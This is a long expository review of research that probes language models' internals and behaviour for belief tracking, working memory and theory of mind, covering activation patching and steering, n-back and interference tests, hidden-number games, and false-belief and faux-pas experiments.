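A positive result shows that the patched activations carry information that can change the answer in that context. A negative result is harder to interpret. *PatchLens* takes it to mean that the relevant information is elsewhere, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the network may have several circuits that do the same job, or that the copied value may not fit its new context.

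Patching one place at a time can also miss interactions. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider a head B that reads the output of an earlier head A. Patching A lets B respond to the change, and patching B leaves A as it was. Suppose that B's output b is normally ma + c, where a is A's output and m and c are constants, and that the answer depends partly on

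(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

where a₀ is A's output in the unpatched run. The first bracket is zero unless someone patches A, and the second is zero unless someone patches B. No single patch can reveal this term, but patching both heads at once can. On one connection in a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.6%. Interactions may therefore often be small, but researchers have to check.

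Researchers sometimes patch only part of an activation, chosen because changing it has a large effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes how this can activate a dormant pathway, which the network doesn't normally use. The patch then changes the answer but reveals little about how the network usually produces it.

### Adding or removing a direction

Steering changes activations without copying them from a particular run. Researchers could average the activations over many stories in which Alice misses the move, and subtract the average over stories in which she sees it. The result is a vector v, a direction in the space of possible activations, which they add to a new run:

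new activations = old activations + α·v

With a positive α, the model should move towards "Elm Avenue" even when Alice saw the truck go. With a negative α, it should move towards "Juniper Lane" even when she didn't. (Concept injection uses the same operation to test whether a model notices the change.)

When Sahin and colleagues steered 22 heads in this way, the model's preference moved by 20.9 logits more than it did with random vectors of the same size. A vector made from stories about outdated photographs moved the preference in the belief stories by 23.2, which gives a reason to doubt that the first vector represents false belief specifically.

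A direction that is good for reading information may not be good for changing behaviour. When Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral's activations along the direction their probe used to read Noor's belief, accuracy on false-belief stories fell from 33% to 30%. A different direction, which separated her belief from the facts, raised it to 66% but lowered accuracy on true-belief stories from 95% to 85%. If every error on a true-belief story counts as a false alarm, d' rises only from about 1.2 to about 1.4, so most of the change was a greater tendency to give the false-belief answer on both kinds of story. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar trade-off with a vector made from stories that explicitly state what a character thinks.

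Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared reading and steering in six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, at eight points during training. Probes could read the target information almost perfectly from the earliest point. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training point, adding the probe's direction affected answers no more than adding random directions did, and in four others it made the answers worse. Xun changed the activations at only one place in the network, so a broader intervention might have worked.

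Different steering vectors can have the same effect on a model's output, so successful steering doesn't show which of them represents a concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, note that some changes to the activations don't affect the output of later layers. If u is such a change, then v and v + u have the same effect on the model's output, at least for small interventions. A steered model's behavior may also be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary text. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt could.

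Removing a direction from an ordinary run tests whether the model needs it. Steele and colleagues found a small set of directions at the position of the question that made models answer according to Anna's belief. When they removed these directions from OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on questions about her belief fell from 95.6% to zero, while removing a random set of the same size made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the model normally uses these directions to answer such questions. It doesn't show that the model uses them only for beliefs, or that it would use them in a more complicated story.

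### Which mechanisms count

Shevlin and Halina warned in 2019 that researchers shouldn't overstate the advantage of access to a machine's internals. One of their two reasons was that neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the people who build them. The methods above have made this easier, but mostly for simple tasks. Sahin and colleagues, for example, used three basic stories in which each belief could go out of date only once.

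The other reason is that even someone who understood every step would still need a theory of which mechanisms count as theory of mind, and more recordings of the model's activations wouldn't settle which theory is right. Suppose the model finds Alice's answer by using a signal that something is out of date and then looking up the old location. Sahin and colleagues note that in people the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. The model's mechanism doesn't qualify if theory of mind requires machinery specific to mental states, but it might if theory of mind requires only keeping track of how a representation differs from the world.

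Using psychological theories to interpret what is inside a model risks a regress. Researchers look inside because they don't trust the model's behaviour, but psychologists built their theories of these capacities largely by studying human behaviour. Shevlin and Halina thought that detailed behavioural measures were still the only reliable test for theory of mind, even in adults.

Millière and Rathkopf reply that our concepts of capacities and our knowledge of mechanisms can revise each other. The truck story shows how this could work. A behavioural test led Sahin and colleagues to particular heads, which also respond to photographs, and that finding suggests new behavioural tests. Sahin and colleagues propose stories with three or more possible locations, or with separate beliefs for Alice and Bob. A signal that only marks something as out of date wouldn't show whose belief it was, so a model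 that succeeded would need some further mechanism, which researchers could then look for.

I think the reply answers the regress, because a theory built from human behaviour can still make predictions about a network that turn out false. But the process may not end with a yes or no about theory of mind. Millière and Rathkopf accept that it may end with new categories designed for machines, much like the new terms Shevlin and Halina suggested.

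### Access to closed models

All these methods require access to a model's activations, so outsiders can usually test the strongest closed models only through their behaviour. Steele and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 made no errors on a simple belief task, but the researchers could intervene only on open models, which had 7 or 14 billion parameters. Companies can study their own models, as Anthropic did when it examined how Claude adds numbers, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

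Mechanistic evidence therefore comes mostly from smaller models. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that even with open access, models above about 70 billion parameters are harder to analyse because they have more components that can interact. One exception is the work of Prakash and colleagues, which included a Llama model with 405 billion parameters.

How far findings from a smaller model apply to larger ones depends partly on whether the smaller model can do the task. In experiments by Steele and colleagues, three models with about 3 billion parameters failed to track beliefs reliably, while three with about 7 billion succeeded. Studying only the smaller models would have been misleading about the larger ones. Findings seem to carry over better among models that succeed. Prakash and colleagues report similar mechanisms in models with 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and Sahin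 and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on Gemma-2-27B-it with similar results.

Size may also matter less than design. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared models that use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation, with models whose heads all work separately. On all three tasks, the grouped models concentrated the work in one or two heads, while the others spread it over tens or hundreds. But outsiders often don't know a closed model's design either, so they can't tell which open models resemble it most.

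Findings from open models can still suggest behavioural tests that anyone with prompt access can run on closed ones. For example, if a closed model also uses the same mechanism for outdated beliefs and outdated photographs, changes to a story that make it fail with one should tend to make it fail with the other.

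## Working memory

Working memory involves holding information and using or changing it, so a test of it should require both. Repeating a phone number only requires storing it, whereas reciting it backwards also requires rearranging it.

A language model has three other sources of information that people easily confuse with working memory. Its context window holds the text of the conversation. Its parameters hold long-term knowledge, such as the capital of France, which stays the same from one conversation to the next. It can also read back any steps it has written out. Working memory in the functional sense would have to be in the activations instead. Working memory is distinct from other kinds of memory in people too. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that brain injuries can damage working memory and spare other kinds, or the reverse.

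Models do worse on memory tests as the number of items grows, and some of their mistakes look like human ones. This is puzzling because every item stays in the context window until the window is full, and attention can reach any token in it. People struggle in these tests partly because each item disappears after they have seen or heard it.

### The n-back task

In an n-back task, the subject sees a series of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter n positions earlier. Here is a short 2-back series:

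| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | K | T | K | R | T |
| Letter two back | – | – | K | T | K |
| Match? | no | no | yes | no | no |

The fifth letter is a lure. A T appeared recently, but it was three letters back. A subject who answers "match" has probably remembered the letter but confused its position.

Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave the n-back task to GPT-3.5, using 50 series of 24 letters at each n from 1 to 3. The model's sensitivity, d', fell steadily and reached about 1 at 3-back. Because people also typically get much worse at 3-back, the researchers concluded that ChatGPT had a capacity limit of about three, strikingly similar to that of humans. The decline persisted when they told the model after each letter whether it had been right, and when they asked it to reason step by step. But the limit of three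 depends on their choice of a d' of 1 as the threshold, so it is weaker evidence of a similarity to humans than the decline itself.

The result is now mainly of historical interest, because part of the decline came from confusion about the task. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis had models write down the letter they took to be n back before saying whether it matched the current one. Given 2-back instructions and a solved example, Qwen 1.5 14B wrote the right letter only 9% of the time, because it nearly always wrote the letter one back. Gemma 2 27B started correctly but drifted towards the 1-back task about halfway through a series. It made more 1-back errors when the experimenters planted such errors in its earlier answers. GPT-3.5 scored 51% at 2-back and 43% at 3-back, similar to Gemma.

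Misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation, though. Llama 3.1 70B evidently understood the task, since it wrote the right letter 99% of the time at 2-back and 93% at 3-back. At 10-back it was right 57% of the time, or 72% after worked examples of every easier version. Both scores are far beyond what most people could do and well above the 5% or so expected from guessing among 20 letters, but accuracy still declined even though every letter was in the context window throughout.

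### Old values and reversed digits

A hospital chart might record a patient's blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125. Someone who needs the current value has to ignore the first two. Psychologists use the term proactive interference for earlier information disrupting the recall of later information. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested models for this by giving each one a stream of updates to 46 labels, such as "tools: plunger" and later "tools: hammer", and asking for the last value of each. The number of updates per label ranged from 3 to 400.

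Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of updates, u:

accuracy ≈ a − b·ln(u)

Each doubling of the number of updates lowers accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. A model that fell from 90% to 80% between 10 and 20 updates would be at about 70% by 40. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same label. Larger models declined more slowly, and some of the largest still did fairly well at 400 updates, but a longer context window made no significant difference. Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun increased only the interference and kept the text the same length. Telling models to forget the earlier values helped very little.

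Wang and Sun contrast this with earlier experiments on people, whose recall stops getting worse after a certain amount of interference, apparently because they detach old values from a label before learning a new one. The comparison is loose, since nobody could track 46 labels at once without notes. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, found that old information disrupted new information more than the reverse in all 39 models they tested, whereas in people new information usually disrupts old information more.

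Models also struggle to repeat a list of digits in reverse. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* (2026) tested 15 frontier models, whose recall was nearly perfect in the original order but fell sharply in reverse. Models with better backward spans also did better on two tests of abstract reasoning, Raven's matrices and ARC-AGI-1. Such correlations are weaker evidence that working memory supports reasoning in models than in people, since a larger or better-trained model tends to do better at most things.

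De Langis and colleagues gave a wider set of tests to six open models released in 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They varied the wording of each test in thirty ways. In the operation span test, the subject checks sums and has to remember a number given after each one. In the reading span test, the subject checks sentences and remembers words instead.

| Test | Range of the six models' accuracy | People, roughly |
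|---|---|---|
| 50 digits forwards | 99–100% | 0% |
| 15 digits backwards | 0–83% | 0% |
| Operation span | 92–99% | 53% |
| Reading span | 66–98% | 48% |
| 2-back | 68–89% | 91% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |
| Picking out the middle letter among conflicting ones | about 40–60% | 93–96% |
| Card sorting with changing rules | 12–32% | 77% |

The models easily beat people on the digit and span tests, did about as well as people on n-back, and did badly on the two tests of control, the flanker task and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task. In the flanker task, the subject gives one answer if the middle letter of a string is C and another if it is B, and the surrounding letters may match the wrong answer, as in BBCBB. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the subject has to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning every 10 to 15 cards.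 The models scored close to the roughly 33% expected from choosing among the three rules at random, so they had learned almost nothing from the feedback. Explicit advice on strategy raised the best model's score to 52%.

Writing out reasoning helped with the flanker task. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on conflicting strings rose from 47% to 91%, although it used several hundred tokens to work out which letter was in the middle. Written reasoning helped little or not at all with card sorting.

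De Langis and colleagues conclude that models have more working memory than people but weaker control. The claim that they have more working memory is doubtful. A model that repeats 50 digits is copying text that is still in its input, and a person reading from a card could do the same. The models' advantage shrinks as soon as the task requires updating. Gong and colleagues also describe a prominent theory on which human working memory capacity is largely a matter of control, meaning the ability to keep attention on the right items when others interfere. On that theory, the results in the table show that the models have excellent storage but mediocre working memory.

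### Finding the letter and using it

Dongyu Gong, who led the ChatGPT study, later looked inside models for the cause of the n-back errors. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) studied 15 open models from three families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained an instruction, three solved series and a test series of 24 letters with four lures. Gong filled in the right answers to earlier letters so that models couldn't imitate their own mistakes. The models didn't write out any steps, and Gong compared the probabilities they gave to the symbols for "match" and "no match".

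The median d' was 2.57 at 1-back, 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, d' fell from 4.28 at 1-back to 1.15 at 6-back. At 2-back, the median model answered "match" to 79% of the lures next to the target position but to only 4% of other non-matching letters. Confusion about the task was rare this time. In 76 of the 90 combinations of model and n, the model's answers fitted the instructed rule better than any other rule. The exceptions were all small models at 4-back or beyond.

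There were two explanations to choose between. According to the precision account, attention is too blurred to pick out one position. A head gives every earlier position j a score s(j), and turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

weight of j = exp(s(j)) / [sum of exp(s(k)) over all positions k]

Suppose the target scores 3, the letters on either side of it score 2, and everything else gets negligible weight. The target then gets 58% of the weight and each neighbour gets 21%, so the head reads a mixture of the three. Dividing all the scores by 0.67 before applying the formula would sharpen attention, raising the target's share to 69%.

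According to the interference account, the head can find the right letter, but the identities of other letters also influence the decision through many routes in the network. Both accounts predict errors on lures, but they differ on where attention should be when a model makes an error and on what should reduce these errors.

Gong first looked at misses, true matches that the model failed to report. The five most important heads attended elsewhere on only 16% of misses at 2-back, 7% at 3-back and 8% at 4-back. In the other misses, they attended to the target, but either their output already favoured the wrong answer or it favoured the right answer and later layers did not preserve it.

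On false alarms to lures, by contrast, a neighbouring position got more attention than the target over 90% of the time. This looks like support for the precision account, but Gong attributes it to these heads attending to the current letter wherever it occurred, which on a lure trial leads them to the lure. The mistake is to treat that letter as a match, and avoiding it requires information about how far back the letter was.

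The activations at the current letter contained that information, since a probe trained on them distinguished matches from lures almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 1.00 at 2-back and 0.98 at 3-back. The models' own answers scored 0.63 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Even when a model mistook a lure for a match at 2-back, the probe classified the lure correctly 95% of the time.

Since a network may not use what a probe can read, Gong also intervened, at 2-, 3- and 4-back:

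| Intervention | Median change in d' |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the letter identity of every earlier item except the target | +0.60 |
| Remove random directions of the same number | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter identity | −1.54 |
| Replace the output of the ten most important heads with its average | −0.93 |
| Do the same to ten random heads | 0.00 |

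Removing the competing letters helped in 42 of 43 cases. It reduced false alarms from 20–30% to about 10% and hardly changed the hit rate. Qwen2.5-14B did better at 3-back with the competing letters removed (3.38) than at 2-back with them present (2.42).

Gong offers a simple model of why one intervention did so much more than the other. In slightly simplified notation,

d' = [S + (1 − r)·B] / √[(1 − r)²·D² + Z²]

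S is how much a real match changes the decision, and B, which is negative, is how far lures push it towards the wrong answer. D is the random variation that other letters cause, Z is the remaining noise, and r is the share of the competing letters' content that the experimenter removes. With invented values of S = 2, B = −0.6 and D = Z = 1, d' is 0.99 when r is 0 and 1.52 when r is 0.5. Sharpening one head removes only the small part of B and D that passes through that head. The formula also implies that complete removal should work best, but it gave a gain of 0.46, which was not the largest, and Gong has no explanation for the discrepancy.

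The large gain from removing competing letters doesn't refute the precision account by itself, because if attention did spill onto the neighbours, blurring their letters would make the spill harmless. The intervention also changes what the heads find, and it requires the experimenter to know which letter is the target. The better evidence against the precision account is that sharpening attention barely helped and that the heads had found the target on most misses. On lures, the heads seem to find the wrong letter, and the model seems to make little use of position information it has already computed.

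This limit isn't inherent in transformers, the type of network behind these models. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, trained a two-layer transformer to do working memory tasks perfectly, and Gong did much the same with n-back. The first layer can copy the letter from n positions back into the current position, and the second can compare it with the current letter. Gong's two-layer models with learned position codes had a d' of at least 6.4 at every n up to 6. The much larger language models apparently don't learn such a clean method from ordinary text. Xiong and colleagues found that they instead hold several items in overlapping representations and have to suppress the irrelevant ones.

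At least for n-back in models of this size, then, the limit comes from selecting among items rather than losing them. Psychologists explain lure errors in people similarly, as competition between items that are all still available, but nobody has shown that the mechanisms are the same. Gong's evidence also comes from a single task in which the model answers immediately. Llama 3.1 70B did much better, but it is a larger model and could write down the earlier letter before answering.

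### Testing memory for something never written

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) object that tests like n-back confuse memory with looking things up in the text. They ask whether a model can keep in mind something that never appears in the text.

In the hidden-number game, the experimenters ask the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. They then insert a scripted reply in which the model says it has done so. Next, they ask one question, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 4?" They start a new conversation for every question and repeat each question 200 times.

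If a player picks a number before hearing the question, and then answers honestly, it says "yes" to 4 exactly when it has picked 4. The chance of "yes" to each question is then the chance that the player picked that number. Since the player must have picked one of the ten,

P("yes" to 1) + P("yes" to 2) + … + P("yes" to 10) = 1

The player may favour some numbers. Someone who picks 7 half the time will say "yes" to 7 half the time, and the chances of a "yes" to each of the other nine numbers will add up to the other half.

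For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05. These models answered "no" for almost every number, which is consistent with treating any particular guess as unlikely to be right. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.64. Three models were close to 1 or slightly above it, including the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 1.085. But when the range was 1 to 3, that model's sum was 2.18, so on average it answered "yes" for about two of the three numbers. When the range was 1 to 20, its sum was 0.08.

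A sum far from 1 is therefore strong evidence that the system is not an honest player with a number in mind. A sum of 1 proves little, because a program that answered "yes" to every question with a probability of one-tenth would also score exactly 1 without ever choosing a number.

In the yes-no game, a version of Twenty Questions, the model is supposed to think of an object and then answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and completed only 13.5% of 200 games without a contradiction. GPT-4o mini lasted about 41 questions and completed none. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of a stable hidden object, but GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games when they told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings by weight, size and so on. This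 suggests that most of its failures were not due to forgetting a hidden object.

The third test is adapted from a magic trick. The model thinks of four numbers, say 3, 8, 5, 2, and repeats them to get 3, 8, 5, 2, 3, 8, 5, 2. It moves the first three somewhere into the middle of the rest, so the series begins and ends with 2. It sets the first 2 aside, and the remaining steps eliminate every number except the last 2. The model must then name the remaining number and the one it set aside, which should be equal. Without written steps, success rates ranged from 0% to 26%. When models could write out their reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 trials and o3-mini in 145. Their written steps named actual numbers, so the task became following instructions on visible text. A model that had learned the trick could also pass without tracking anything, by giving the same number twice.

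### Whether there was ever a number to remember

A person who says "got it" without choosing a number would also fail Huang's games, but this would not show a memory problem, because the person had no number to forget.

There is good reason to think this usually happens in models. The parameters and the text so far completely determine the activations, and chance enters only when the software picks the next token. Shkolnikov (2026) illustrates the consequence with a thought experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. Suppose we run the game many times, always taking the most probable token until the model must reveal its number, and only then sample at random. The model may answer 3 in one run and 8 in another, but its state before the question was identical in both, so it can't have been holding 3 in the first and 8 in the second.

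*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem based on a similar idea. The theorem concerns an agent that sees only the public conversation, and two possible secret words that both fit the conversation so far. Some guess will require different replies for the two words. The agent can't tell which word is the secret, so it must reply with the same probabilities in either case, and it can't be right in both. The paper concludes that such an agent can't leave the secret undetermined by the conversation and also answer consistently with it.

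The theorem rules out only a secret that could differ while the text stays the same, not one that the text itself fixes. A program that always plays Hangman with the word "cat" needs no private memory and never contradicts itself. A language model could in principle do something similar by computing 7 from the wording of the request and keeping it in the activations at those tokens, where later positions could read it. That would be a silent choice, even though identical conversations would always lead to the same number. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do this.

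Behavioural evidence suggests that language models mostly don't retain a secret they haven't written down. Baldelli and colleagues had models host Hangman, then split the conversation into several copies. They asked for the secret word in one copy, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word that fitted the clues. Ordinary chat models, whatever their size, failed to confirm their own word and reject the rest.

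In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) played five games of Bulls and Cows with ChatGPT's voice mode in November 2026. ChatGPT was supposed to choose a five-digit number and report, for each guess, how many digits were in the right place and how many were right but misplaced. A program chose only guesses that fitted every earlier answer. ChatGPT contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh guesses in every game. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the program guessed it, ChatGPT replied that two digits were in the right place. When asked for its number at the end, ChatGPT said in one game that it had forgotten, and in the other four it named a number that conflicted with most of its answers.

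Better play wouldn't have shown that a model had chosen a number. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that never commits to a number. At each turn, it picks any number that fits its earlier answers and replies as if that were the chosen one. Players needed an average of 5.92 guesses against this host, the same as against an honest one. This is another form of the logical problem from research on chimpanzees, and with models, researchers could try to solve it by examining activations. If a model had silently chosen 7, a probe might find 7 in its activations before the first question, and changing it should change the later answers.

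Huang's results are therefore better evidence that models don't silently choose a number than that they choose one and lose it. This is still a real difference from people, who can choose a number on request and keep it to themselves. But how much the difference matters in practice depends on the product around the model, and the same network might keep a secret number in one system and lose it in another. Baldelli and colleagues found that models could stay consistent once they had private notes that returned to the prompt at every turn. Kocakir and Ugurdag note that many systems discard a model's written reasoning after each turn, though some newer ones keep it.

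### Reasoning without written steps

A fairer test of silent memory requires the model to compute a specific result and then use it. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* was", a model that doesn't write any steps has to work out that the performer was John Lennon, keep that result in its activations, and use it to reach Yoko Ono. Hu and Lewis mention 2024 work by Biran and colleagues, which found that early layers often computed the intermediate result without the model writing it down, but later layers then failed to complete the second step.

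Such reasoning is still hard to learn from general text, at least for models of moderate size. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study from November, asked models for a person's year of birth in questions that required a second, unstated person as an intermediate step. When no intermediate step was needed, every model was right at least 99.1% of the time. With one, most models did little better than guessing. Only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, reached about 50%, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text. Leading closed models are presumably much larger, and the results give no reason to think that improvement stops at 8 billion parameters.

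Researchers are also developing ways to see what a model is holding before it writes anything. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic present one such method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the method measures the average effect of a model's activations on later output to look for concepts the model is ready to put into words. Using it just after a model has agreed to think of a number might show whether any particular number stands out.

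## Theory of mind

A system can answer many theory-of-mind test questions correctly without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone. It may follow a rule about behaviour, such as that people look for things where they left them. It may also draw on facts about psychology, like a student who can describe the false-belief test but misjudges what a friend knows.

Using inferences about other minds to make one's own choices is a separate ability from making those inferences. Most tests of machines have required only predictions about characters in a story. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could track characters' beliefs but struggled to choose suitable actions based on them.

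### A false-belief story and its controls

In one story Kosinski used, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. John comes home and wants to play with the cat. He should look in the basket, where he left it, and ChatGPT-4 gave that completion 99.4% of the time.

That answer alone doesn't show that the model tracked John's belief, because several simple rules also give the answer "basket". Kosinski therefore added three versions in which John's belief is true. In one, John is present when Mark moves the cat. In another, Mark phones John afterwards to say where the cat is, and John believes him. In the third, Mark plays with the cat and puts it back in the basket. The table shows what some rules would predict.

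| Rule | John away | John present | John phoned | Cat put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | basket | box | box | basket |
| Where the cat is now | box | box | box | basket |
| Where the cat isn't | basket | basket | basket | box |
| Where John put the cat | basket | basket | basket | basket |
| Where the cat was when John was last there | basket | box | basket | basket |

Each rule fails at least one version. The last rule is the most serious rival because it fails only when John learns about the move by phone. If someone extended it to cover phone calls, it would pass every version. This is the same logical problem found in research on chimpanzees. But a system would have to learn the extended rule, and the more kinds of evidence a test includes, the more the rule has to cover.

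### ToMnet

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built a network called ToMnet that passed a false-belief test without any language. ToMnet predicts what artificial agents will do as they move around a grid. One part of the network summarises how an agent behaved in past episodes, another summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to make the prediction. The researchers didn't program in any rules about what agents can see or believe.

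In the main experiment, the agents could see only the five-by-five block of squares around them. Each agent preferred one of four coloured objects but had to reach a star first. One time in ten, the objects changed places at the moment the agent reached the star. An agent that was too far away to see the change would still head for where its preferred object had been.

For the false-belief test, the researchers moved an agent past its preferred blue object and on to the star. If the blue object then moved within the agent's view, the agent became much less likely to turn back towards the object's old position. If it moved outside the agent's view, the agent turned back as before. ToMnet's input showed the whole grid, including the blue object's real position, but it still predicted both patterns correctly. It mainly erred by predicting that distant changes would affect agents somewhat, although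 they had no immediate effect. Its predictions followed the same pattern even when the researchers had removed all such changes from its training.

Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that ToMnet had implicitly learned that agents act on their own representation of the world, even when that representation is mistaken. By contrast, Shevlin and Halina took ToMnet to show that a system can pass traditional theory-of-mind tests by reading behaviour alone. Psychologists had suspected this was possible but couldn't demonstrate it with animals, because nobody knows everything an animal has learned.

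A behavioural rule could explain the result. ToMnet may have learned that an agent goes back to wherever its preferred object was when the agent was last near it. Its success without seeing changes in training doesn't exclude this, since an agent's ordinary movements also reveal how far it can see. But ToMnet's training history doesn't prove that it used such a rule. Children also learn about other people's minds partly by watching what people do, and a network that learns from behaviour could still come to represent beliefs. Shevlin and Halina's conclusion is therefore plausible but unproved, because a pass on this test fits both explanations. To settle the matter, researchers would have to look inside ToMnet for a state that represents where the agent believes the object is, and then alter that state.

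### The dispute over language models

Kosinski's first version of the test, from February 2023, had no true-belief controls. GPT-3-davinci-003, from November 2022, solved 90% of the false-belief tasks. Kosinski revised the stories after reviewers' comments, and the model's score fell to 60%. When he added the true-belief controls and required every answer to be right, it fell to 20%, which is below the average for three-year-olds. ChatGPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. Much of the older model's apparent success thus came from a tendency to answer that the character held a false belief, even when the belief was true.

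ChatGPT-4 solved 90% of the tasks about mislabelled containers and 60% of those about moved objects. Across the eleven models, scores on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.98, which Kosinski took as a sign that both relied on a single ability. This is weak evidence, because the models ranged from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4 and almost any two language tests would correlate strongly across such a range.

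Ullman had meanwhile tested the older model, which he called GPT-3.5, on eight altered stories. In each one, the character (or, in the last, the person in the question) should no longer have the false belief. The table gives the probability the model assigned to the wrong answer when asked what that person believed.

| Alteration | Wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The popcorn bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% |
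| Sam can't read the label | chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | the first container | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket | 99% |

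Small changes to the prompt could also change the model's answer. In an earlier version of the paper, Ullman reported that the model also failed a question about what Sam, holding the transparent bag, loves eating. He later traced this failure to what seems to have been a stray double space in the prompt. With a single space, the model favoured "popcorn", the correct answer.

Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the forty tasks, and that a few failures aren't enough to tell how often a model fails. He also suggested that GPT-3.5 might not have understood transparency. This is a fair point about the transparent containers, but it doesn't explain the error about Mark. That story requires no knowledge of materials, and a model that tracked beliefs should have handled the question about Mark as easily as the one about John. The error fits better with Ullman's explanation that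 the model had learned a pattern from many similar stories in which someone looks in the wrong place.

However, some of the altered stories are confusing. The one in which Mark phones John still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened in the room. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave alterations of this kind to 757 people. GPT models did poorly on them, as Ullman had found, but people also failed half of them. If many people with theory of mind fail an item, a model's failure on it is weak evidence that the model lacks theory of mind.

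### The faux pas test

Strachan and colleagues tested 1,907 people. About 250 of them took the main set of tests, which covered false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas and "strange stories" about matters such as misdirection. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B each took every test in 15 separate chats. The researchers also wrote new items for the tests that were already public, so that models couldn't rely on text from their training.

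People and the models all scored almost perfectly on tests of false beliefs. GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony, hints and strange stories, but noticeably lower on faux pas. LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest model, beat people on faux pas with a perfect score in all but one chat.

In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa arrives, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 correctly answered that Jill would be hurt, but it usually responded that the story didn't specify whether Lisa knew. The GPT models answered that the speaker had known in only two of the 349 responses the researchers examined.

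Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might generate several possibilities but be unable to rank them, or it might identify the most likely one but avoid committing to it. To test these, they asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every story right.

The correct answer for every story was that the speaker didn't know, so a model that always gave that answer would also get a perfect score. The researchers therefore wrote new stories in three versions, in which the speaker's remark suggested ignorance, knowledge or neither. They gave these to the models and to 900 people. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction for both ignorance and knowledge, and it gave an uncertain answer in 42 of the 90 neutral cases. LLaMA2-70B answered the neutral stories and those that implied knowledge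 in much the same way. It also classified every story as containing an inappropriate remark, whether or not it did. Its perfect score on the original test therefore probably reflected a bias towards reporting faux pas.

GPT-4's low score, by contrast, came mostly from caution. Strachan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's efforts to stop the model from making unsupported claims caused this caution, but they didn't test that explanation. Ranking the two models by their scores on the original wording would have put them in the wrong order.

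A false-belief test may make different demands on people and models. People have to set aside their own knowledge of where the object is, which is part of why young children find the task hard. A model with no point of view of its own may not have to do this, so matching a person's score doesn't necessarily mean it has the same ability.

### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu and colleagues think the evidence looks mixed partly because some researchers test whether models give the same answers as people, while others test whether they reach those answers by the same computation. A stronger claim is that this computation is literally a theory, meaning a model of how beliefs and desires cause actions, which the system runs backwards to infer an action's most likely mental causes. Psychologists disagree about whether people do this. People may instead simulate what they themselves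 would do, or judge more directly from visible cues.

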